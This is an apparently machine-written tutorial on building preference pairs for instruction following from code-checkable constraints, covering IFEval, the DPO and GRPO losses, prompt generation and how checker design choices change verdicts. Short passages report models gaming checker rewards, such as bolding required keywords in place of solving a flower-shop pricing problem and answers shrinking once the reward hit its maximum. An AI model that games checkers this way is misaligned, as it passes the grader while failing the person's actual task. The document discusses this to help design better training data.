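# Building instruction-following preference pairs from code-checkable constraints, and filtering out prompts where all or no samples pass

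## What checkable constraints and preference pairs are

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a written request, or prompt, asks. Many prompts set a task and also exact conditions on the form of the answer, such as a word limit, a file format, or a word to avoid. A model can write a fluent answer and still miss one of these conditions. One remedy is to collect two answers to the same prompt, one that meets the conditions and one that does not, and train the model to make the first more likely relative to the second. If the conditions are simple enough, a short program can check which answer meets them, so no human or second model has to judge the answers.

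A shop might send a model this prompt:

> Describe a folding bicycle for a shop website. Answer in valid JSON with the keys title and body, use fewer than 60 words, use only lower-case letters, and do not use the word compact.

The first sentence is the *base prompt*, the task without the added constraints. The second sentence adds four constraints, so *k*, the number of constraints in a prompt, is 4. Each constraint has a *type*, which is a template such as "use fewer than … words". Most also have *parameters*, the values that fill the template, such as 60 in this example.

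This response passes:

```
{"title": "city folding bicycle", "body": "this bicycle folds in ten seconds and fits under a desk. the aluminium frame weighs eleven kilograms, and the seven gears handle most hills. mudguards and a rear rack come fitted."}
```

This one fails:

```
{"title": "folding bicycle", "body": "a compact bicycle for trains and small flats. it folds in ten seconds, weighs eleven kilograms and has seven gears."}
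```

The failing response is valid JSON with the right two keys, has 24 words counting the keys, and contains no capital letter. It fails only because it contains the word "compact". A response's *hard score* is 1 if it satisfies every constraint in its prompt and 0 otherwise. Its *soft score* is the fraction of constraints it satisfies. The failing response has a hard score of 0 and a soft score of 3/4, while the passing response scores 1 on both.

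### What a program can decide, and what it misses

A constraint is *closed-form* (also called verifiable or checkable) when a short program can test whether a response satisfies it, using only the response text and a few parameters, without judging meaning. This program is called a *checker*, or verifier. For the bicycle prompt, a JSON parser checks the format, a counter checks the length, a comparison with a lower-cased copy of the text checks the case, and a string search checks for the banned word.

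Code can't check a constraint such as "keep the tone friendly". Someone has to read the response and judge it, and two readers may disagree. Developers usually give this work to a second language model, an "LLM judge". In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) call constraints that code can check "hard" and the others "soft", and they tested how well code and a judge handle each kind. Each test item has an instruction and two responses, and the method has to pick the response that follows the instruction better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints (length, format or keywords), code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and the judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints (style or content), code picked correctly 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%. The judge was weakest on keywords and length, which mostly require counting.

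All four figures look odd compared with the 50% that random guessing would score. The most likely reason is that a method can give both responses the same verdict and that such a tie counts as a miss. A language model also wrote the code for each item, so a carefully written checker could probably score above 60.6%. The ordering is still clear, and later work keeps the same division. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) tests models with code on two benchmarks of checkable constraints and uses a model as evaluator only on a third, where code does not apply.

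The first advantage of a checker is that its labels are inexpensive. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, generated 48,000 prompts from combinations of 23 checkable constraints. With, say, 16 responses to each prompt and four constraints per prompt, a data set of that size needs about three million verdicts, which a laptop can produce but a panel of annotators cannot.

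The labels are also repeatable, because a program returns the same result for the same text every time. By contrast, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ComplexIF* that replacing one LLM judge with another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of models hardly changed. A repeatable label can still be wrong. If a prompt asks for a fixed closing phrase and the model puts that phrase in bold, the formatting marks make a plain string search fail a response that most readers would pass.

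A larger gap is that none of the four bicycle checkers tests whether the response is about bicycles. The response `{"title": "a", "body": "b"}` passes them all. Training can push a model toward such answers. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) give an example from a model they trained with checkers as the only source of reward. The prompt posed a pricing problem for a flower shop and required certain keywords, some highlighted text and at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem.

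In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) measured the same drift over a whole run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues published for training. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, and the median length of answers to held-out prompts had dropped from 114 words to 28.5. The median was down to 18 words by step 390. Answer length did not collapse in a comparison run whose reward included judged requirements on content.

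Both of these cases come from reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new responses and, once it finds a loophole, can be rewarded for it at every step. This is less likely with a fixed set of pairs. But if the passing response in a pair is the worse description of the bicycle, training on that pair still pushes the model toward the worse description.

### IFEval

The standard list of checkable constraints comes from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They wanted to avoid human grading, which is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and grading by a model, whose mistakes would affect the scores. So they used only instructions that a simple deterministic program can verify, which excluded ones like "write with a funny tone". They wrote down 25 types in nine groups: keywords, language,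 length, content, format, letter case, punctuation, how the response starts or ends, and combinations such as giving two separate answers. A short Python function checks each type. Four of the types cover the bicycle prompt almost exactly.

| Bicycle prompt | IFEval type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| valid JSON with the keys title and body | JSON Format | the two keys (IFEval asks only for JSON, with no particular keys) |
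| fewer than 60 words | Number Words | "fewer than", 60 |
| only lower-case letters | All Lowercase | none |
| no "compact" | Forbidden Words | compact |

IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, so the bicycle prompt has slightly more constraints than any of them. Zhou and colleagues appended randomly chosen constraints to base prompts, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked and edited the prompts by hand. They report accuracy per prompt, which is the average hard score, and accuracy per instruction, which is the share of all individual constraints satisfied. Each has a strict and a loose version, and the loose one allows stray formatting and opening pleasantries. On the strict version in 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 83.57% of the constraints but got only 76.89% of the prompts fully right. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model,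 scored 55.76% and 43.07%. Per-prompt accuracy is lower because a response that misses one constraint fails the whole prompt.

Those scores soon rose. *Eureka* (September 2024), an evaluation of nine large models, found that the stronger ones scored near 100% on IFEval's content and language groups. A year later, Pyatkin and colleagues noted IFEval scores above 80% from models with only two billion parameters. Xu and colleagues now describe frontier models as near perfect on the benchmark.

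Some of this rise came from training on the test's own constraint types. IFEval's list was an obvious source of training data because each type already had a working checker, and changing a parameter or the base prompt was enough to make a new example. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, a 2024 Nvidia model, which describes making synthetic training prompts this way. Their own training mix also draws on the IFEval types. They conclude that most models overfit to the 25 types. To show this, they built a successor, IFBench, from 58 new types, and leading models that did well on IFEval scored below 50% on it.

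IFEval scores can also drop by as much as 61.8% when someone rewords the prompts or reorders the instructions in them, according to a finding cited in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026). A gain on IFEval after training on its constraint types is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at following exact requirements in general. Models still often fail to meet such requirements. Xu and colleagues put up to three constraints from IFBench into one conversation and tested 14 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint on 48.4% of the tasks.

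### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A *preference pair* is a prompt $x$ with two responses, a *chosen* response $y_w$ (w for winner) and a *rejected* response $y_l$ (l for loser). In most preference data a person or an LLM judge picks the winner, but here the checkers do. The two bicycle responses above are one such pair.

Training on pairs needs a rule that connects "this one won" to something adjustable in the model. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

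$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the language model to earn high reward from it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They begin with the second stage, whose best possible outcome has a known form:

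$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model writes the whole response $y$ when given $x$. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

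$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, but it depends only on the prompt. It is the same for both members of a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which training makes as small as it can:

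$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$. The log-ratio $d(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference model. It measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratio has risen to 2 for the chosen bicycle text and fallen to −3 for the rejected one, the bracket inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47.

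Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by how badly the model currently orders the pair, so pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

Two features of the loss matter when checkers label the data. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. Also, if a pair always carries the same label, widening the gap always lowers the loss a little more, so the developer has to decide when to stop training.

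Length is a further complication. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so a long response can swing the loss more than a short one. With a constraint like "fewer than 60 words" the rejected response will often be the longer of the two. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response, written $|y|$:

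$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\, \frac{d(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \beta\, \frac{d(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

If the log-probability of every token falls by 0.1, the plain log-ratio is −30 for a 300-token response and −6 for a 60-token response. Dividing by length makes both −0.1. This also shrinks the numbers inside $\sigma$, so $\beta$ has to be larger to compensate.

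### GRPO, the main alternative

Checkers can also feed reinforcement learning directly, without pairs. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of responses, and each response gets a reward, for instance its hard score. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the *advantage*, which determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. If two of eight bicycle descriptions pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Limits on the size of each update, and usually a penalty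 for distance from a reference model, keep training stable. Because GRPO judges each response only relative to others for the same prompt, it needs many samples, 64 per question in DeepSeekMath and 16 in most of the runs by Pyatkin and colleagues. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the samples agree, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. In practice, GRPO differs from DPO in that it draws new responses from the model as it changes, while DPO in its basic form uses a set of pairs built beforehand.

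Building that set takes five steps, and training follows:

1. Generate prompts by adding constraints, with their parameters, to base prompts.
2. Write a checker for each constraint type and test it.
3. Sample N responses to each prompt and run the checkers on all of them.
4. Choose a passing response and a failing response to the same prompt as a pair.
5. Drop the prompts that offer no such pair, because all N responses pass or all N fail.
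6. Train the model on the remaining pairs with DPO or its length-normalised variant.

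## Generating prompts with checkable constraints

A training prompt with checkable constraints has a visible part, which the model reads, and a hidden record of constraint types and parameters, which the checkers read. Training needs tens of thousands of these prompts, so developers generate them automatically. Kim and colleagues built a full five-step pipeline for this, aimed at creating preference pairs. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, writes all the text without human supervision.

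### Five steps from seed to finished prompt

The pipeline starts from existing instruction-following prompts, such as those in IFEval. Given a few examples of prompts with their constraints removed, the model removes the constraints from the remaining prompts. For example, "Describe an electric kettle in exactly three paragraphs, without using commas" would become "Describe an electric kettle".

Stripping gives only one base prompt per seed, so in the second step the model reads a few randomly chosen base prompts as examples and writes 20 new ones at a time. One might be "Describe a folding bicycle for a shop website".

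A model that writes thousands of prompts repeats itself, so the third step removes near-duplicates. A small embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns each prompt into a vector, and prompts with similar meanings get vectors with a high dot product. Kim and colleagues drop a new prompt if its dot product with a seed or another new prompt is too high. They would probably drop "Write web-shop copy for a fold-up bike", even though it shares almost no words with the other bicycle prompt.

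The fourth step picks k constraint types at random, provided that they do not contradict each other, and fills in their parameters. Some parameters can be drawn at random, such as the choice between "at least" and "at most". Others, such as a sentence that the response must contain, have to fit the task, so the model writes them. For the bicycle prompt, code could draw the four types along with "fewer than" and 60, but the model has to choose JSON keys and a banned word that fit the topic. A banned word drawn from a dictionary, such as "volcano", would not have appeared in the answer anyway.

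Finally, the model rewrites the base prompt and its constraints as one natural request. That produces the bicycle prompt as a shop might type it, along with a record like this:

```
base prompt       Describe a folding bicycle for a shop website.
json_format       keys = title, body
number_words      relation = fewer than, n = 60
all_lowercase     (no parameters)
forbidden_words   words = compact
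```

The checkers test responses against the record, not the wording of the request, so if the rewrite changes a constraint, they test for something that isn't in the prompt. Kim and colleagues published a sample prompt that requires two responses separated by six plus signs, but their list of constraints defines the separator as dashes. Unless the checker accepts both, a response that follows the prompt exactly will fail.

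Their 23 constraint types fall into roughly six groups:

| Aspect of the response | Constraint types |
|---|---|
| Words | an alliteration of X words; at least or at most X words of Y or more characters; no word longer than X characters; keywords in a fixed order |
| Sentences | each sentence longer than the one before; at least or at most X words per sentence; a given first word for the nth sentence; a given sentence somewhere in the response |
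| Start and end | a given opening sentence; a closing "TL;DR" summary; a last sentence in quotation marks |
| Letter case | a capital at the start of every word; all vowels in capitals; only the nth sentence in capitals |
| Punctuation | no full stops; at least or at most X exclamation marks; exactly X parentheses; at least or at most X placeholders in curly brackets |
| Layout | X bold words; X italic words; X labelled parts; X numbered headings; two versions of the answer, the second better than the first |

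Kim and colleagues kept these types distinct from IFEval's 25 so that they could use IFEval as a test. They also ran the same pipeline with IFEval's types to make harder test sets, with about 500 prompts for each value of k. The bicycle prompt uses IFEval types, so it would be a test prompt in their scheme.

They generated nearly 16,000 training prompts at each of k = 4, 5 and 6, about 48,000 in total. The average prompt length rises from 71 words at k = 4 to 98 at k = 6. They chose high values of k partly to keep the training prompts unlike IFEval's, which have at most three constraints, and partly because more constraints allow more grades of quality between a perfect response and a useless one.

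### Appending constraints to existing prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues use a simpler method. They sample prompts from the public data set used to train the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 chat models and append one or more constraints to each. A dictionary of conflicts lists the constraint types that may not appear together. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts made this way.

Appending has an advantage over rewriting because the sentence added to the prompt is the constraint's own template, so it always matches the record. But the base prompt still contains its original author's requests. If it were "Describe a folding bicycle in two short paragraphs", the generator could append the JSON constraint without detecting the conflict, and no checker would test for the two paragraphs. Fixed templates could also teach a model to respond to particular wording, which is a real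 concern because IFEval scores can fall far when prompts are reworded. Neither team reports training on both kinds of prompt to compare them.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of six open models, describes a way to generate prompts without starting from existing ones. The team wrote templates for writing tasks, such as an essay, a tutorial or a professional email, and combined each task with one to five constraints drawn from 37 types in 15 categories. The generator samples new keywords, counts and positions for each prompt and excludes 13 incompatible pairs of types, such as two different requirements on the first word. The mix leans heavily toward easy prompts, with 41.5% having one constraint and 1.9% having five. The K2 Team used the results as pre-training text, but the prompts would also work for preference pairs.

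Two smaller projects also append constraints. *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2025) gives each constraint a short list of candidate values, so the blank in "Answer within … words" can be 20, 30 or 50. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi et al., 2026) draws constraints one at a time and filters out any that conflict with those already chosen.

| Recipe | Base prompts | Types | Constraints per prompt |
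|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | new, written by a model | 23 | 4, 5 or 6 |
| Pyatkin and colleagues | existing chat prompts | 54 (25 from IFEval, 29 new) | 1 up to a maximum of 6 |
| *K2-Horizon* | the team's own templates | 37 | 1 to 5, mostly few |
| Wang and colleagues | 52,000 existing questions | about 60 | 1 to 3 |
| Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues | one third existing, the rest new | 26 | 1 to 6, mostly 3 to 5 |

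All five start from a fixed list of constraint types. A developer can also start from an existing prompt and have a language model find its checkable constraints and write the checkers, as Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) do in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*.

### How many constraints per prompt

The recipes differ most in k, the number of constraints per prompt. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that 56.4% of IFEval prompts have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three. A developer who wants to match the test would use the same mix.

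The most direct evidence on k comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, who varied one choice at a time in their training data. They trained with GRPO, not DPO, so the results may not carry over to preference pairs. In one series of experiments, they raised the maximum number of constraints per prompt from one to six. With Tülu-3-8B-DPO, which had already gone through preference training, runs with a maximum of five or six did better than runs with a maximum of three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

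For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the picture is less tidy. An online summary of the results of Pyatkin and colleagues gives these accuracies:

| Maximum constraints in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on IFEval | 71.2% | 79.9% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy on IFBench | 48.9% | 53.1% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 54.1% |

IFEval accuracy is highest with six constraints per training prompt, but IFBench accuracy is highest with three. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about three points. The IFBench gap between three and six constraints could easily be noise. The gap between one and three is harder to dismiss, and it is consistent with the paper's conclusion that training on more than one constraint per prompt helps.

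This result may not carry over to preference pairs. The reward in these runs was a sum over the constraints, so a response that satisfied four out of six got a higher reward than one that satisfied three, and GRPO could learn from a prompt even when no response was perfect. A pipeline that accepts only perfect responses as chosen gets no pairs from such a prompt, so the best k for preference pairs could well be lower. In Kim and colleagues' DPO experiments, prompts with six constraints did train the model less well than prompts with four.

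The number of constraints is also a crude measure of difficulty. *K2-Horizon* reports that its response generator, GPT-OSS-120B, reasoned for a median of 3,600 tokens before answering. The median rose to 9,600 with the constraint "all lowercase words should appear at most N times", but was 2,000 to 3,000 for including a keyword or avoiding a word. A prompt with that one counting constraint can therefore take more reasoning than a prompt with three keyword constraints.

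Later steps will change whatever mix of constraint counts a developer chooses. In the K2 data, single-constraint prompts made up 41.5% of the prompts but about half of the responses that passed every check, presumably because they are easier to pass. The team then removed exact duplicates among the prompts, and the single-constraint share fell to 22%. Templated tasks with one constraint can produce only a limited number of different prompts. Adding constraints raises that limit quickly. With 23 constraint types, there are 23 choices at k = 1 and 33,649 possible sets at k = 5, before conflicts rule some out.

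### How wide to draw the parameters

Most constraint types have a number or a word to fill in, and a model might learn to handle only the values it has seen. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this by training, again with GRPO, on three versions of the same constraints and measuring accuracy on IFEval. The first version took its training values from the same range as the test values, and the second took them from a wider range that included the test range. The third used a disjoint range. For "at most N sentences", for example, training values ran from 20 to 40 and test values from 1 to 20.

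The disjoint range consistently gave the lowest scores. The wider range did about as well as the matching range, and often better. The wider range is therefore the sensible default, since developers rarely know which values users will ask for.

The disjoint range may have done poorly because the model did not generalize to new values, or because many answers would stay under a limit of 20 to 40 sentences anyway, which gives the model little practice at being brief. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. It also covers only constraint types that the model trained on, so it does not show whether wide ranges help with new types.

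For the bicycle prompt, this suggests drawing the word limit from a broad range, perhaps 15 to 150, even if the test uses only limits near 60. Extending the range to 900 would add nothing, because shop descriptions of bicycles are rarely that long.

### Which types to train on and which to hold out

To counter overfitting to IFEval's constraint types, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more for training, called IFTrain, and kept them separate from the 58 types in IFBench. They designed IFTrain around basic skills that models lacked, such as counting, copying and formatting. Some of the types resemble things a user might want, such as a required first word or exactly two paragraphs. Others are pure exercises, such as wrapping every pair of words in double angle brackets or placing a keyword as the mth word of the nth sentence.

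To see how much the number of constraint types matters, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25. Adding IFEval types helped much less on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints. They conclude that a larger and more varied set of types helps generalization, but these runs only weakly support that, because every run included all of IFTrain.

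They also removed one category of constraints at a time from the training data. IFEval accuracy fell most without the length or keyword constraints. It hardly changed without the letter-case or format constraints, and the model still reached 89.65%. Part of the reason is that, before the training, the model already satisfied 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints but only 68.6% of its length constraints, so it had far more to learn about length. But removing the letter-case and keyword constraints had quite different effects, even though the model's initial accuracy on them was similar (82.9% and 79.3%). A developer with time to write only a few checkers should probably begin with length and keywords.

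Training can improve accuracy much more on the constraint types it covers than on held-out ones. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on its own responses, first with supervised fine-tuning on those that passed and then with DPO. On test prompts with one constraint from their own list, accuracy rose from 60.36% to 85.56%. On IFEval, whose constraints they treated as outside the training distribution, it rose from 68.22% to 68.50%. The same training raised the IFEval accuracy of the older Llama-2-7B by nine points and lowered that of Mistral-7B by three.

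New base prompts matter as well as new constraints. For IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues combined new constraints with tasks from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, so that neither the tasks nor the constraints could have appeared in training.

Even so, their two lists are more similar than "held-out" suggests. Both include the rule that a keyword must be the mth word of the nth sentence. Both also have a palindrome constraint, which requires one palindrome in IFTrain and at least ten in IFBench. Both have the model copy a span of text, by character position in IFTrain and by word position in IFBench. Kim and colleagues' constraints include similar near-matches with IFEval, such as the request for two versions of an answer with a separator between them. A stricter split would hold out whole families of constraints, such as everything that involves copying,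 rather than just individual templates.

The sampling also needs to correct for constraint types that conflict with many others, such as JSON, because these will drop out of many random combinations and become rare in the data. Xu and colleagues faced a similar imbalance when they selected tasks for their benchmark. They first kept every task that contained a rare constraint type, then added other tasks one at a time, skipping any with a type that had already reached a cap. The same procedure would work for training prompts.

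### How generation goes wrong

If the bicycle prompt also said "use only capital letters", no response could pass, because the prompt already requires lower case. Conflict tables prevent such contradictions. For each constraint type, the table lists the types that may not accompany it, and the generator removes those from the pool after each draw. Some entries are not obvious. In its IFEval-style test, the persona study avoids combining letter-case constraints with a required language, since IFEval's case constraints also require English. It also avoids combining a rule that wraps the whole response in quotation marks with titles or fixed endings. For the bicycle prompt, JSON rules out any constraint that puts text outside the braces, such as one requiring a closing "TL;DR" line.

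A table of pairs stays manageable because few pairs conflict. *K2-Horizon* rules out only 13 of the 666 pairs formed by its 37 constraint types. But some contradictions involve three constraints. Suppose the bicycle description must have at least eight sentences, at least ten words in every sentence, and fewer than 60 words in total. Any two of these constraints can be met together, but not all three, because eight sentences of ten words already make 80.

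Other clashes depend on the parameters. One of the sample prompts from Kim and colleagues requires a story in which every sentence has more words than the one before, and it also fixes the opening sentence. That sentence has 26 words, so the fifth must have at least 30. The prompt also requires at least seven words of 12 or more characters and forbids any word longer than 12, so at least seven words must have exactly 12 characters. Meeting all these constraints is possible but difficult. Worse, four of their eight sample prompts at k = 5 require all vowels to be capitalized and also prescribe a word or sentence containing lower-case vowels. A response can satisfy both constraints only if one of the checkers ignores case.

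A single parameter can make a prompt impossible to satisfy. IFTrain's copying constraint requires the model to reproduce the text between two character positions. The bicycle base prompt has 46 characters, so an instruction to copy characters 60 to 90 of it has no correct answer. Drawing the parameters after choosing the base prompt, and checking them against it, prevents this. If an impossible prompt remains, every sample fails and the later filter removes it, but the compute used for sampling is wasted.

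A constraint can also be so easy that any normal answer satisfies it. "Use fewer than 900 words" would have no effect on a bicycle description, and neither would a ban on "volcano". Such a constraint makes k look higher than it is and never separates a good response from a bad one. IFTrain avoids this problem for banned words by taking the word from the prompt. A model has to pay attention to the constraint to describe a folding bicycle without using the word "bicycle". For any type of constraint, a developer can sample a few answers to the base prompt alone and run the checkers on them. If nearly all pass, the constraint is too easy for that task.

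The hardest failures to catch are constraints that do not suit the task. If the bicycle prompt gains the constraint "answer with one of the following options: yes, no, maybe", the response "yes" passes without describing anything. In the flower-shop problem from Pyatkin and colleagues, the model had to use the word "interview" at least five times while working out a profit. A sample prompt from Kim and colleagues requires a data model for medical records that includes a five-word alliteration. Under several of IFTrain's copying constraints, the model must not answer the request, so these constraints are unsuitable for combining with almost any other.

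People can spot these mismatches, but slowly. Annotators checked every prompt in IFBench for compatibility, which is feasible for 300 prompts but not for 60,000. Wang and colleagues, who give the example of a long story with a ten-word limit, also relied on manual checks. Xu and colleagues handled the worst cases by type, removing 71 tasks that contained any of four IFBench constraints that cannot be combined with free-form topics or other constraints. For training data, the practical choice is probably to ban a few constraint types in the same way and have a language model read each finished prompt and reject the mismatched ones. Checkers cannot detect the mismatches. "Yes" passes the bicycle prompt's new constraint and a proper description fails it, so the two could become a preference pair that teaches the model to prefer "yes".

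## Writing the checkers and testing them

Every constraint type in a prompt's hidden record needs a checker. The four for the bicycle prompt take only a few lines each:

```
number_words(text, n):
    return count(split_at_whitespace(text)) < n

all_lowercase(text):
    return text == to_lower(text)

json_format(text, required):
    data = parse_json(text)            # if parsing fails, return False
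    return data is an object and keys(data) == required

forbidden_words(text, banned):
    for word in banned:
        if whole_word_search(word, to_lower(text)): return False
    return True
```

The prompt leaves several details open. Whoever writes the checkers has to settle them, and some of these choices affect whether a response passes.

### Choices that change the verdict

The word counter treats anything between two spaces or line breaks as a word. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu et al., 2026) counts words the same way. Under this rule, "full-length" is one word, and so is a free-standing bullet mark. A rule that also splits at hyphens counts "full-length" as two words. Whether to count JSON keys is also an open question. The counter above includes `"title":`, although the shop's customers never see it. Splitting at spaces doesn't work for Japanese or Chinese,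 where a whole paragraph may contain no spaces and count as a single word.

The lower-case checker compares the text with a lower-cased copy of itself. Digits and Chinese characters have no case, so they pass. Python's built-in `islower()` returns false for any text without at least one lower-case letter, so the response "42" passes this checker but fails `islower()`. IFEval avoids part of this problem by asking for English as well as lower case.

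For JSON, the checker above requires exactly the two keys. A checker that only looks for those keys would accept a third, such as "price". The most important choice in practice is probably whether to accept a code fence, the lines of three backticks that models often put around code. A chat window displays fenced JSON neatly, but a JSON parser rejects the backticks. Zhan and colleagues asked six models for JSON with given keys and accepted only bare, parseable output. With the plainest wording, 86.9% of the outputs did not parse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never passed, while DeepSeek Chat passed 70.7% of the time. The paper gives no cause, but a model as strong as Sonnet 4.6 can write valid JSON, so code fences are a likely explanation.

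Correct keys are also weak evidence of correct content. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests a checker for JSON tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software. Checking only the keys let through 437 of 500 wrong calls. Adding checks on the tool's name and the argument values cut that to 187, and checks for extra and duplicate keys cut it to 62. Only an exact comparison with the right call brought it to zero. A bicycle description has no single right answer to compare with, but its checker can at least require both values to be non-empty strings.

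The main choice in checking for banned words is whether to match whole words or substrings. A substring search for "compact" also catches "compactly" and "compacted", which the shop may well want, but one for "car" fails any description that contains "carry". A whole-word search avoids that error but misses every inflected form. If those forms matter, it is safer to list them in both the record and the prompt.

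Two responses show how much depends on these choices. The model put this one inside a code fence, with the backticks on separate lines before and after it:

```
{"title": "folding city bicycle", "body": "this bicycle folds compactly in ten seconds and fits under a desk. it weighs eleven kilograms and has seven gears."}
```

This one is longer and has no fence:

```
{"title": "seven-speed folding bicycle", "body": "this lightweight bicycle folds in ten seconds, so you can carry it onto a train, up the stairs or into a caf\u00E9. the aluminium frame weighs eleven kilograms. puncture-resistant tyres, full-length mudguards and a rear rack come fitted, and the seven gears handle most hills. it comes in black, dark green, pale blue or red."}
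```

JSON allows "é" to be written as `\u00E9`. The capital E is part of the escape sequence and disappears when a program parses the text.

| Checker | Choice | Fenced response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | parse the output as it stands | fail | pass |
| JSON | remove a code fence first | pass | pass |
| Fewer than 60 words | count everything in the output | pass (27) | fail (60) |
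| Fewer than 60 words | count only the two values | pass (23) | pass (58) |
| Fewer than 60 words | count the values, splitting at hyphens | pass (23) | fail (61) |
| Lower case | test the raw output | pass | fail |
| Lower case | test the parsed values | pass | pass |
| No "compact" | search for a substring | fail | pass |
| No "compact" | search for a whole word | pass | pass |

Every choice in the table is defensible, but different combinations can reverse a preference pair. If the developer removes fences, searches for whole words and runs the other two checkers on the raw output, the fenced response passes and the long one fails. If the developer keeps the whole-word search but requires bare JSON and tests only the parsed values, the results are reversed.

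For a prompt that asks for JSON, the cleanest design is to parse the output once and pass the values to the other checkers. Checking raw JSON can cause other problems besides the capital E. JSON writes a line break inside a string as `\n`, so "compact" at the start of a new line appears as `\ncompact`, and a whole-word search misses it because the letter n comes directly before the c. Where a checker's requirement may not be obvious, the prompt should state it, for instance by asking for JSON "without a code fence".

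### Hard and soft scores

Let $v_i(y)$ be the verdict of the checker for constraint $i$ on response $y$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For a prompt with $k$ constraints, the hard score $H$ and the soft score $S$ are

$$H(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} v_i(y), \qquad S(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i(y)$$

The hard score is a product, so one failed checker makes it 0, while each failure lowers the soft score by only $1/k$. With the strictest choices in the table, the fenced response and the long one each fail two checkers, so both have a hard score of 0 and a soft score of 1/2. With the most lenient choices, both score 1 on both measures.

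The average soft score over a test set differs from IFEval's per-instruction accuracy, which pools the constraints from all prompts before dividing, so that a prompt with three constraints counts three times as much as a prompt with one. The two figures are guaranteed to agree only when every prompt has the same k.

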